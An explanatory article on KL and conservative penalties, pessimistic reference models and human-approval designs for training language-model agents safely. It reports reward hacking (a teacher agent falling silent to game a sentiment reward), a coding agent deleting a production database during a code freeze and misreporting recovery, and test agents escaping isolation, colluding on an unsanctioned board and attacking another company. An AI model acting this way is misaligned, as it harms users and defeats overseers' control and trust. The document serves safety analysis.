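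They first suppose that the trusted person never takes a certain action, and that the reference model, having seen limited evidence, gives it a probability of 0.1%. The reference model still predicts the person extremely well. An agent that matches the reference model exactly, and so also takes the action 0.1% of the time, has a KL penalty of zero. But its KL divergence from the person is infinite, so staying close to the reference model does not guarantee staying close to the person.

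The main argument concerns new situations. It uses *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised form of learning that no real computer can carry out. The predictor treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the person acts, gives shorter programs more weight at the start, and then reweights them by how well they predict what the person does. For each hypothesis H there is another, H′, which behaves like H until some event happens for the first time, and after that does whatever earns the most reward. H′ is a slightly longer program because it has to describe the event and the reward.

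Before the event, H and H′ make identical predictions, so no amount of data from that period can separate them. If H′ is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of H's weight. When the event happens, the predictor must therefore give at least about a millionth of its probability to pure reward-seeking. An agent can switch to that behaviour for a one-off penalty of about 14 nats, with little or no further penalty however long it continues.

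More training data would reduce the problem only slowly. H′ can no longer use an event in the data as its trigger, but simple new events keep occurring, such as the first day of a new year. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

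They still prefer KL to *total variation distance*, a measure based on the differences between probabilities. Under a limit on that distance, only the actions with the highest reward gain probability, even when the reference policy is the trusted person. KL at least keeps an action's probability at zero if the reference policy never takes it.

A chi-squared limit would penalise the switch much more heavily, at about a million instead of 14. But the penalty depends only on how improbable the new behaviour was, so it would be just as high for an agent that reacted to the new event with an unusual and excellent plan.

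### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student and also served as the reference. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. A constant penalty per token was hard to set, because it was either too weak to matter once the agent found a high-reward strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing. The researchers instead gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

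With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the reference model predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats it did this only part of the time.

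An agent that always does something the reference model does once in 22,026 conversations is 10 nats from that model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved further than that from the people the model imitates. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and chose the unmodified model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

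Lengthening the conversations without raising the KL budget left empty messages about as frequent at 10 nats and made them more frequent at 20. A low average KL per token is therefore little reassurance in a long conversation, because a single high-KL token can change everything that follows while adding little further KL. Developers should monitor the total KL instead.

The experiment has limits, most of which Cohen and colleagues point out. Silence is rude but harmless. It is also simple for reasons unrelated to this reward, so the result does not confirm the theory's claim that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple. They discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it had learned too little. The reference model also had no special training as a teacher. A model fine-tuned on real lessons would probably give silence a lower probability, so an agent that fell silent would have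 a larger KL divergence from it. The experiment does confirm that an agent can behave in simple, uncharacteristic ways while staying close to a language model, and that reinforcement learning finds such behaviour.

### Asking for help

Their remedy changes the reference model and leaves the penalty as it is. An ordinary predictor of what the trusted person would do next averages over plausible hypotheses. The pessimistic version gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading hypotheses gives it.

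| Hypothesis | Routine action | Unusual action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Lowest | 90% | 0% |

The lowest values add up to 90%, and in the remaining 10% of cases the system asks a human what to do. If the true description of the person is among the leading hypotheses, the pessimistic probabilities are never higher than the person's own, so a limit on KL divergence from this reference is at least as strict as the same limit from the person. Cohen and colleagues describe the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They cite an earlier proof that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over time, so requests for help eventually become rare.

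Nobody has tested this on a language model, because no one knows how to compute it for a large network. Several copies of a model could stand in for the hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the copies might miss the same explanation. They also accept that the method could limit a system capable of outperforming people.

The remedy is also a blanket rule. In the table, the unusual action gets 0% because one hypothesis excludes it, whether the action would be harmful or helpful. In conservative Q-learning, a low Q-value makes the agent choose something else, so nobody learns whether the rejected action was good. With the remedy, the agent asks for help, which gives a person the chance to approve the action.

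### Caution hidden in the training of reasoning models

Companies now train many models to reason by rewarding answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding. Generating the answers is slow, so the training often uses answers that an older version of the model wrote. Researchers call this *off-policy* training. Some recent methods don't correct for the age of the data at all. They use the older version as the reference and adjust the model until

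$$\beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} \approx A(y)$$

for each sampled answer, where the *advantage* A measures how much better that answer is than others to the same question. At first sight, this aims at the exponential formula of the KL penalty. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, showed that it usually doesn't.

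The equation can't hold for every answer at once, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Training therefore settles on a compromise. With ρ for the ratio π/π_old, the compromise satisfies

$$\log\rho + \tau\rho = \frac{A}{\beta}$$

where τ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up. The solution uses the Lambert W function, the inverse of *xeˣ*, so Sakhi and colleagues call this the *Lambert-tempered* target. At τ = 0 it is the exponential formula. At τ = 1 the left-hand side is the function that Huang and colleagues used in χPO, though nothing in the training loss mentions a chi-squared penalty.

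| A/β | Ratio under the exponential formula | Ratio with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 7.9 |

The two formulas treat bad answers almost identically, but one raises the probability of answers that look very good by a factor of 3.7 and the other by a factor of 148.

This caution depends on how the programmer calculates the advantage. Adding the same constant to every answer's advantage is harmless in many algorithms, but here it changes τ. In a method called OAPL, the advantage that the theory prescribes makes τ slightly negative. The target is then more aggressive than the exponential formula, because the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1 gives the largest boost to the answers that have already gained most. OAPL's developers used a much larger β to calculate the advantage than to limit how far the model moves. Sakhi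 and colleagues explain that this choice, which the theory did not justify, pushes τ back above zero.

They propose a simpler rule, which subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and adds β. This guarantees that τ is at least 1. Suppose a model can give only four answers, all equally likely, and β is 0.1. The right answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. The exponential formula makes the right answer almost certain, while the new rule raises its probability from 25% to about 88%. That is worse if the checking program is reliable, but it keeps the model's answers varied and limits the damage if the program has made a mistake.

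Sakhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems with groups of four answers. With their rule, training remained stable at β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. With OAPL's theoretical advantage, the model's answers lost their variety at the smaller values and its accuracy fell. The new rule also worked better when the answers came from a version of the model up to 256 training steps old. The tests used a single β for OAPL's advantage, so the results don't show how the rule compares with OAPL as its developers ran it.

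Pessimism has a narrower meaning here than in conservative Q-learning. The loss has a term only for answers that the older model wrote, so it reduces how much probability those answers gain but, unlike conservative Q-learning, does not push down the rest. An answer that was never sampled keeps roughly its old probability, apart from small changes caused by the network's generalisation and by shifts in the probability of other answers.

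A helpful new answer therefore loses little under this kind of training. Once the model happens to write it, its probability can rise several-fold in each round, because the reference is an older version of the model that is replaced as training goes on. A one-in-a-million answer whose probability grew by a factor of 3.7 ten times would reach about 48%. The obstacle is that the model must first write the answer, and a group of four answers has only a four-in-a-million chance of including it. A harmful answer that the checking program rewards can become more likely in the same way, and no fixed reference model limits how likely it becomes.

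## A command-line agent under a blanket penalty

Suppose a company wants to train a language-model agent that maintains servers by typing shell commands, using logs of past sessions so that it can't damage anything while it learns. Conservative Q-learning looks suitable because it lowers the values of commands missing from the log, but the company first has to decide which commands count as missing. This is harder than it is for a robot arm or an Atari game because almost all of the agent's commands are new strings.

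### What counts as unseen

Exact matching is the simplest rule. Kumar and colleagues estimate the behaviour policy by counting how often an action occurs in a situation and dividing by how often the situation occurs. In an agent's log, the situation includes everything printed so far, such as file sizes and times of day, so each situation occurs once, with one command. The estimate gives that command a probability of 1 and every other command 0. If the recorded command is `find /var/log -name "*.gz" -mtime +30 -delete`, which removes compressed log files more than 30 days old, the same command with 31 days counts as unseen. So does whatever another administrator typed for the same problem an hour later, because that session has a different history. If the values were stored in a table, the penalty would fall on everything except a copy of the original session.

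A designer could instead use a language model to compute the command's probability and treat anything below a threshold as unseen. This penalises long commands. A command of 60 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of 0.9^60, or 0.18%, while a command of three tokens at 0.3 each has 2.7%. With a threshold of 1%, the long command counts as unseen although every token in it was the expected one, and the short, surprising command passes. An action's probability is also divided among the different ways of writing it. If the model deletes old logs half the time but spreads that probability evenly over a hundred versions of the command, each version gets 0.5% and falls below the threshold.

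Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length but can hide a single unlikely token. If 59 tokens each have a probability of 0.95 and one has 0.001, the geometric average is still 0.85. The unlikely token could be the name of the wrong folder, or the name of the right folder on a machine that the model has never worked on. A destructive command need not contain any rare token, as the example of the `data` folder showed.

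The remaining option is to measure how similar a command is to recorded ones. Wanjari did this for robots by placing each situation and action in the same space and measuring distances. He scaled the situations to a common range but left the actions unscaled, because how hard a motor turns has a physical meaning that distance should reflect. Text has no such natural scale. An extra space turns `rm -rf ~/old`, which deletes one folder, into `rm -rf ~ /old`, which deletes the user's whole home directory, though the two are spelled almost identically. Two commands that both clear old logs may share almost no characters.

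Wanjari's justification for a distance penalty also fails here. It assumes that true values can't change arbitrarily fast between nearby points, so subtracting enough per unit of distance gives a safe underestimate. If one character can turn a useful command into a disaster, the penalty per character has to be as large as the loss the disaster causes. A penalty that large would rule out practically every command that differs from a recorded one. A representation based on what commands do would work better, but building one requires data on their effects, including those of harmful commands.

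Sampling actions to penalise is also harder for a command-line agent than for a robot. A robot's penalty can use random motor settings, which a code sketch in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws from the range −1 to 1, because each one is a movement the robot could make. Random strings of characters would almost never run as commands, so penalising them would only teach the network to give gibberish a low value. The samples have to come from a language model, with the limits already described for CHAI.

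### An agent with eleven choices

These difficulties disappear if the designer fixes the list of actions in advance. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay, 2026) does this for an agent that looks up insurance rules. In the United States, insurers require advance approval (prior authorisation) for some medical procedures, and the rules are scattered over many documents. At each step the agent either fetches one of ten candidate passages or stops. When it stops, a rule-based program decides the request from the fetched passages. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each passage fetched. An episode lasts at most 20 steps.

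The agent is a small network with about 265,000 parameters, not a language model. It learned from 2,000 episodes generated by simple policies, such as always fetching three or five passages. The requests were synthetic, and Sharifullin and colleagues tested each policy on 200 new ones.

| Policy | Correct decisions | Steps | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always five passages | 62.0% | 6.0 | −0.26 |
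| Imitation | 92.0% | 20.0 | −1.06 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 92.0% | 20.0 | −1.06 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 62.5% | 3.4 | 0.01 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 92.0% | 10.6 | −0.12 |

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) matched plain imitation exactly and never stopped before the limit. It made more correct decisions than the policies that had produced its data, but on the reward it was trained on, it returned −1.06, worse than the −1.00 a policy would get by stopping at once and getting every request wrong. Direct preference optimisation, which here learned from pairs of better and worse recorded steps, reached the same accuracy with about half the passages.

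Sharifullin and colleagues say CQL suppressed stopping as an unseen action because it occurs only once per recorded episode. That can't fully explain the result. If each of the 2,000 episodes ended with a stop, stopping made up about 24% of the 8,352 recorded steps, well above an even share among eleven actions. Imitation, which has no penalty, never stopped either. The network's input may be a bigger cause, because it leaves out how many passages the agent has already read, and the fixed-number policies used that count to decide when to stop. Without that count, a network that always takes its top-scoring action would keep fetching wherever fetching is the more common action.

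The penalty did not correct this habit, though, and judging by the formula, it appears to have reinforced the habit by favouring the more frequent action. A clearer reward did help. When Sharifullin and colleagues doubled the reward deduction for each passage to 0.2 and collected new data, CQL stopped after 14.9 steps on average and lost only half a percentage point of accuracy.

### The nearest matches for language-model agents

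Nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses conservative Q-learning's penalty to train a tool-using language model to avoid catastrophic actions. Repeated literature searches in 2026, with different wordings, found only near matches. A company may have tried it privately. The closest published systems all reduce the agent's choices to a short list, as the insurance agent does.

*SeqRoute* (Xu, Zheng and Wang, 2026) used CQL to choose which of two language models answers each turn of a conversation, a weak one with 8 billion parameters or a strong one with 70 billion that costs ten times as much per token. Each conversation has a fixed budget, and exhausting it carries a 5-point penalty, compared with a reward of at most 1 point for a good answer. Logs normally contain no budgets, so Xu and colleagues replayed 10,000 conversations under five invented budgets and worked out when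 the money would have run out. This gave them 2.38 million recorded steps, many of which ended with the budget exhausted. The trained router ran out of money in under 1% of conversations, compared with more than 31.8% for imitation.

They credit the conservative penalty with part of this, arguing that the data seldom show the expensive model in use when the budget is low. Their method makes this doubtful. They had both models answer at every turn and recalculated the budgets afterwards, so the data should include many low-budget situations where the expensive model was used and the 5-point loss applied. If so, the router learned to avoid bankruptcy from many examples of it, and a shell agent would need a log with many ruined servers to learn to avoid ruining them.

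In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) trained a controller from logs to choose what a language-model agent does next from seven operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. The controller raised scores by 18.2 percentage points on an adapted customer-service benchmark and by 13.2 on a database one. They used advantage-weighted regression, not CQL, and point out that the controller can't learn strategies outside its data. A designer can easily check that the data cover all seven operations, but this check can't separate harmless actions from harmful ones, because listing a folder and erasing it are both tool calls.

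Situations can be reduced to a small table in the same way. *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took 296 recorded episodes of an agent using tools and described each situation by the type of task, a rough measure of progress, and whether the agent had already called a tool. Coverage can then be counted, which shows where data are missing, but a small table does not by itself keep the estimates sensible. One of the estimators the paper tested produced Q-values of 10,000 to 100,000 in magnitude, when the average result in the data was 0.44.

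### A full disk

How much a blanket penalty would hurt a shell agent's performance depends on what its unseen commands do. The following example and its numbers are invented.

A server's disk is full. The usual fix, deleting old logs, appears throughout the recorded sessions and is worth 1.0. Deleting unused software images would free more space and is worth 1.2. Deleting the folder that holds the company's only customer database would also free a lot of space, but is worth −99. No recorded session includes either of the last two actions.

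With a table of values, CQL can't distinguish the two unseen commands. Suppose α is 0.5, the penalty distribution gives each of the three commands a third, and both unseen values start at 0. With the step size used earlier, each unseen value falls by about 0.017 per update, reaching −16.7 after 1,000 updates, while the usual fix settles at 1.33. The agent therefore picks the usual fix, which avoids the disaster but forgoes 0.2. If the server has no old logs to delete, only the two unseen commands are left, with equal values. An agent that broke the tie at random would destroy the database half the time.

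A neural network would give the two commands different values, depending on which recorded commands they resemble. If the record contains many harmless folder deletions, the network might well give the higher value to deleting the database.

### When avoiding everything unseen pays

Let *p* be the share of catastrophic commands among the unseen ones that the agent would run without a penalty, and suppose that the rest are all as good as the new fix. An agent that runs them earns 1.2 with probability 1 − *p* and −99 with probability *p*. An agent under a penalty strict enough to exclude everything unseen always earns 1.0. The two are equal when

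$$1.2(1-p) - 99p = 1.0, \qquad p = \frac{0.2}{100.2} \approx 0.2\%$$

Counting commands gives the same answer. A catastrophe scores 100 less than the usual fix and a helpful new command scores 0.2 more, so it takes 500 helpful commands to offset one catastrophe. If more than 1 in 501 unseen commands is catastrophic, avoiding all unseen commands is the better policy.

If there is no usual fix and the only alternative is to do nothing, worth 0, the threshold becomes 1.2/100.2, or about 1.2%. A catastrophe is then worth −99 and a helpful command 1.2, so it takes 82.5 helpful commands to offset one catastrophe.

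The break-even value of *p* also changes if a program inspects each unseen command before it runs. Suppose the program stops 95% of the harmful commands and none of the helpful ones, and the agent uses the usual fix whenever it is stopped. A harmful proposal then earns 1.0 with probability 0.95 and −99 with probability 0.05, for an average of −4.0. Setting 1.2(1 − *p*) − 4.0*p* equal to 1.0 gives *p* = 0.2/5.2, or about 3.8%.

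| Alternative to running unseen commands | Average cost of one harmful proposal | Gain from one helpful command | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual fix | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Doing nothing | 99 | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| The usual fix, with a check on unseen commands | 5 | 0.2 | 3.8% |

A check that catches most of the harm is worth having even if it often blocks helpful commands. If it stopped a tenth of them, the threshold would fall only to 3.5%, and if it stopped half, to 2.0%.

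The thresholds depend heavily on the invented values. The threshold without a check would be 0.02% if losing the database were worth −999, and about 1% if the new fix were worth 2.0. The calculation also favours the unpenalised agent by treating *p* as fixed. If the scoring network overrates destructive commands, making the agent draw more candidates and run the highest-scoring one will raise *p*, just as drawing more candidates favoured wrong answers in best-of-N sampling.

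So a blanket penalty can be the right choice for a server with a reliable usual fix and irreplaceable data, where one disaster in 300 new commands would be enough to justify it. The case against it comes from the second and third rows of the table, because agents often face problems with no usual fix, and a designer can usually build some sort of check.

### New situations

CQL penalises unseen actions but not unseen situations, which the trained policy can still encounter. This matters less for a walking robot, which keeps returning to similar postures, than for a shell agent, which reaches new situations within a step or two.

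From then on the agent relies on how the network generalises. Suppose the disk is full because a faulty program is writing a huge file every minute. A network trained on logs where deleting old logs worked will probably still rank that command first, and the penalty will still keep the estimated value of stopping the faulty program low. The agent deletes the old logs, the disk fills again, and it deletes whatever logs have appeared since. Its commands are all familiar even though the situation is new, and no term in CQL's training loss measures how unfamiliar a situation is.

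A designer could add such a measure. Wanjari's distance combines the situation with the action, so a recorded step in a rare situation loses some of its value even if the action is common. For a live agent, the designer would have to compute the distances at each step and decide what the agent should do when every available action is far from the record. Lowering all the values by the same amount doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it still takes the action with the highest value. An unfamiliar situation has to lead to a different kind of behaviour, such as gathering more information or asking somebody.

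### Scaling the penalty by uncertainty

A penalty that grows with uncertainty, like the one in pessimistic value iteration, spares unseen commands that the network has good reason to rate highly. In the full-disk example, suppose the network estimates 1.2 for both the new fix and deleting the database, because both free a lot of space. The penalty then has to be less than 0.2 for the new fix and more than 0.2 for the deletion, which happens only if the network is more uncertain about the deletion.

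A dangerous command need not be an uncertain one. If the record contains thousands of folder deletions and no session that cleared software images, an ensemble of networks could easily agree about the deletion and disagree about the new fix. The penalty would then block the helpful command and allow the database to be deleted. Uncertainty depends on how much data there is about a command, and here the data include many deletions that happened to be harmless.

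Uncertainty is a useful signal in tasks where unfamiliar answers are mostly bad, such as the maths problems used to test caution. For shell commands, its usefulness depends on whether the record contains enough deletions that went wrong.

### Penalising only what a rule can recognise

Another design penalises specific bad actions instead of unfamiliar ones. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, argue that a computer environment can often detect a bad move with little effort but can't easily tell whether an agent is making progress. They attach a rule-checking program to the training environment. When the agent does something forbidden, such as running a destructive command or acting before a required check, the program penalises that particular action. The agent also earns the usual reward for finishing the task and a credit for doing what the rule requires.

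This is online training, so the agent tries commands and sees the results, but in a disposable container instead of on a real server. Li and Shi tested it on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, with five training runs per method of Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| | Penalty on harmful actions | Reward for the outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Harmful actions per attempt | 0.66 | 3.71 |
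| Productive actions per attempt | about 13 | about 4 |

Harmful actions fell by more than four fifths, and not because the agent did less. The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs. But both agents failed at around nine tasks in ten, and Li and Shi acknowledge that they haven't shown the same effect in a capable model, whose performance could suffer more from a badly chosen rule. An average of 0.66 harmful actions per attempt would also be far too many on a server that holds the only copy of any data.

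When they trained with the penalty and no reward for the outcome, the agent's success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. For the same reason, they advise against penalising unproductive steps. Agents learned the permitted alternative more reliably when training included a few scripted demonstrations of it, because a credit can't reinforce an action the agent never tries.

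Rules of this kind do not penalise the new fix for the full disk, because clearing software images breaks none of them. They stop the deletion of the database only if one of them covers it. Li and Shi wrote theirs by hand, and a rule that looks for `rm -rf` would miss `find` with the `-delete` option, or a command that empties the database file. A rule that checks results, for example by comparing the database folder before and after each command in the training container, would be harder to get round. The rules are the check in the break-even calculation, so what matters is the fraction of catastrophic commands they catch.

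### Penalising irreversible actions

A designer can sort commands by whether they can be undone, instead of listing the bad ones. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) sorted an agent's possible moves into four kinds: ask the user, search without changing anything, make a change that can be undone, and make one that cannot. A second model, the controller, scores each kind by its expected chance of success, minus a penalty for the interaction, minus the chance of a critical error, meaning an irreversible action without the required authorisation. The agent then writes a command of the highest-scoring kind, and the choice holds for one turn.

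The logs used in offline learning contain no results for moves the agent didn't make. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) tries to fill this gap by training a model on paired comparisons. Liu and colleagues instead copied the state of ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools, at 1,036 points and ran every permitted kind of move from each. Such results are available only where the designer can copy the environment.

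The controller raised the benchmark's overall score by 0.02 to 0.06, depending on the size of the agent, on types of task it had not trained on, and it intervened on only some of the turns. In an earlier test on the development tasks, a controller that intervened nearly all the time lowered the score by 0.07, so Liu and colleagues made it hand back control once it had proposed the same kind of move three times in a row.

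However, critical errors increased in every evaluation of the final controller for which Liu and colleagues give figures, and they say the result concerns competence, not safety. The weights may be part of the reason, since measuring irreversible harm does little good if the reward gives it little weight. In the training settings they list, a critical error counts as much as a failed task, so a change that adds five points of success and four points of critical errors looks like an improvement. In the full-disk example, the error would count about a hundred times as much, and the same change would sharply lower the reward.

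Their training data are also noisy. When they repeated the labelling three times, the best move changed at 345 of the 725 points shared by the repeats.

A designer can also make more actions reversible. If a backup reduced the loss of the database from −99 to −9, the threshold in the first row of the table would rise from 0.2% to about 2%. When the disk is full, however, there may be no room for a backup.

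### Asking a person first

The agent could instead show its unseen command to a person before running it. Suppose the person always recognises a harmful command, the agent then uses the usual fix instead, and the time and delay of each question reduce the reward by *c*. Asking earns 1.2 − 0.2*p* − *c*. This is better than always using the usual fix if *c* is below 0.2(1 − *p*), and better than running the command unasked if *c* is below 100*p*.

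| Share of harmful proposals (*p*) | Run it unasked | Usual fix | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.20 − *c* |
| 0.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 − *c* |
| 1% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 − *c* |

Asking does best near the threshold, where the other two policies are about equally good. It is worthwhile there if the loss from asking is no more than 0.2. That limit falls as harmful proposals become rarer. When 0.05% of proposals are harmful, the loss must be below 0.05.

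This makes the definition of "unseen" important again. Under exact matching, the agent would ask before almost every command. Forty questions at 0.05 each would reduce its return by 2.0, which is more than the repair is worth. In the offline tests by Liu and colleagues, always asking scored 0.16 below the best fixed choice, and always searching scored 0.01 below it. Always taking the irreversible action scored worst, at 0.21 below.

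Asking the user once also doesn't prevent critical errors. Liu and colleagues made the agent ask the user something at 1,028 points and then let it carry on as it liked. It committed a critical error in 4.3% of these runs, compared with 3.7% of the 218 runs in which they made it take an irreversible action straight away. Irreversible actions were possible at only some of the points, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But the question was general, and the agent could still do something unauthorised on the next turn. A question protects the database only if it is about the particular command and the system blocks that command until the user approves it.

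The person can also make mistakes, and one who approves 5% of the harmful commands protects the server only as well as the automatic check did, while taking more time per command. It is probably most efficient to combine the designs by running read-only commands without asking, letting the agent try new commands where a backup exists, and asking a person about the few that nobody could undo.

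## Familiar actions that did harm and unfamiliar actions that helped

The break-even calculation for the shell agent used an invented figure for the share of unfamiliar commands that do damage. No real figure seems to exist, but two well-known failures and two well-known successes of AI systems give some idea of whether unfamiliar actions tend to be more dangerous than familiar ones. People remember these four cases because they were striking, so the cases don't show how often such events happen.

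### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, the coding agent on Replit, a platform for writing and running programs, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period without any changes, and had told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. According to SFist (2025), the agent afterwards called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". These statements are also generated text, so they are weak evidence of why it deleted the database.

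The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. LatestLY reproduces his post saying that the rollback worked, and Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The OECD's incident record, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to permanent data loss, but at least part of that record is AI-generated.

These accounts don't give the exact command, so judging whether it would have counted as unseen takes some guesswork. Developers routinely empty test databases to start afresh, so the type of command was probably familiar. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, the one that real users depend on. The harm came from the choice of database and from ignoring the freeze.

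Exact matching would have flagged the deletion, but it would also have flagged nearly everything else the agent did that day. Grouping commands by type would probably have missed it, unless the groups separated test databases from production ones.

A program that enforced Lemkin's instructions by blocking all changes during the freeze would have prevented the deletion without estimating how unusual it was. Replit's fixes don't depend on past data either. Fortune lists automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases keeps production data out of the agent's reach during development. Better rollback reduces the loss from a bad deletion, as the backup did in the shell-agent example.

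### Agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

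Some of their actions were strictly new, because they used previously unknown security flaws. But the test called for new ways to exploit software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. A blanket penalty on unseen actions would have lowered the value of a legitimate new solution as well as that of the break-in.

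The general behaviour, however, was not new to the main model involved. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and probed the limits of their tools, during a training run that contributed to this model. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also rose during the run. A penalty fitted to that training record would have treated probing as familiar and well rewarded, whereas one fitted to an earlier model's behaviour might have discouraged it more.

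The agents had the information they needed about what was allowed. METR describes agents that joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. OpenAI quotes others that refused to take part because they judged it unethical. The same technique could be a correct answer when used on the test's target and an attack on another company's servers, so how rare the technique is doesn't distinguish the two.

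OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on some of the recorded sessions and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These are OpenAI's own figures for safeguards that it had not applied during the test.

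### A move that people rarely play

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where human tradition strongly discouraged one. Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. AlphaGo included a network trained on human games to predict expert moves. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, this network gave the move a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000.

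A penalty fitted to the human games could have suppressed move 37. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and move 37 improves the expected result by 0.1 over the other moves, which are all equally good. With a KL penalty, a policy would play move 37 half the time if β were about 0.011. With CQL's chi-squared penalty, α would have to be about 0.00001 for the same result. At an α of 0.01, the policy would play it only 0.06% of the time.

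AlphaGo instead used the human-trained network to direct its search towards moves that people were likely to play, while a second network and fast simulated games estimated how good the resulting positions were. Bailey infers in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the estimated value of move 37 must have been very high to overcome its low probability. The low probability made the search less likely to examine the move but did not reduce the value AlphaGo assigned to it.

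AlphaGo could also test its estimates by playing. Google DeepMind describes how the program first learned from human games and then played thousands of games against versions of itself. A learner with only the human games would have had almost no evidence about a move like this one, so a high estimate for it could easily have been an error, like the one for action 4 in the first example.

Most moves that an expert would play once in 10,000 times are presumably bad, and they tend to be forgotten. Move 37 does show a weakness in asking a person before taking an unfamiliar action, since the commentators' first reaction suggests that an expert might well have rejected the move. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but he said the move changed his mind, and he called AlphaGo creative.

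### Proofs of open problems

An online catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős listed 652 as still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on them for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Each model had one attempt per problem and a budget of $300, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

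GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

Two of its five answers went against what Erdős expected. Problem 1 concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that no fixed fraction works. Problem 74 concerns networks coloured so that linked points have different colours. It asks whether an infinite network can need infinitely many colours even though every finite part of it is very close to needing only two. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that it could, but Astra proved that three colours are enough if the parts are close enough to two-colourable.

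If a whole proof counts as one action, a penalty on unseen actions would have applied to every possible solution, because no complete proof of any of the 68 problems existed. It would have applied equally to the far more numerous wrong attempts. If each step counts as an action, the proofs look more familiar. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine known ideas in new ways.

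But small departures add up over a long proof. Suppose a reference model would choose each of ten steps in a proof one time in ten, and every other step with certainty. Although none of these steps is strange, the model would write the whole proof only once in ten billion attempts. A policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence from the reference model of 23 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about ten billion.

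Some of the proofs were not rare for Astra itself. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, in all four. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that each set of solutions contained three distinct arguments. A penalty for moving away from Astra's own behaviour would have done little harm on these problems. The test did not measure how likely an earlier version was to find the same arguments.

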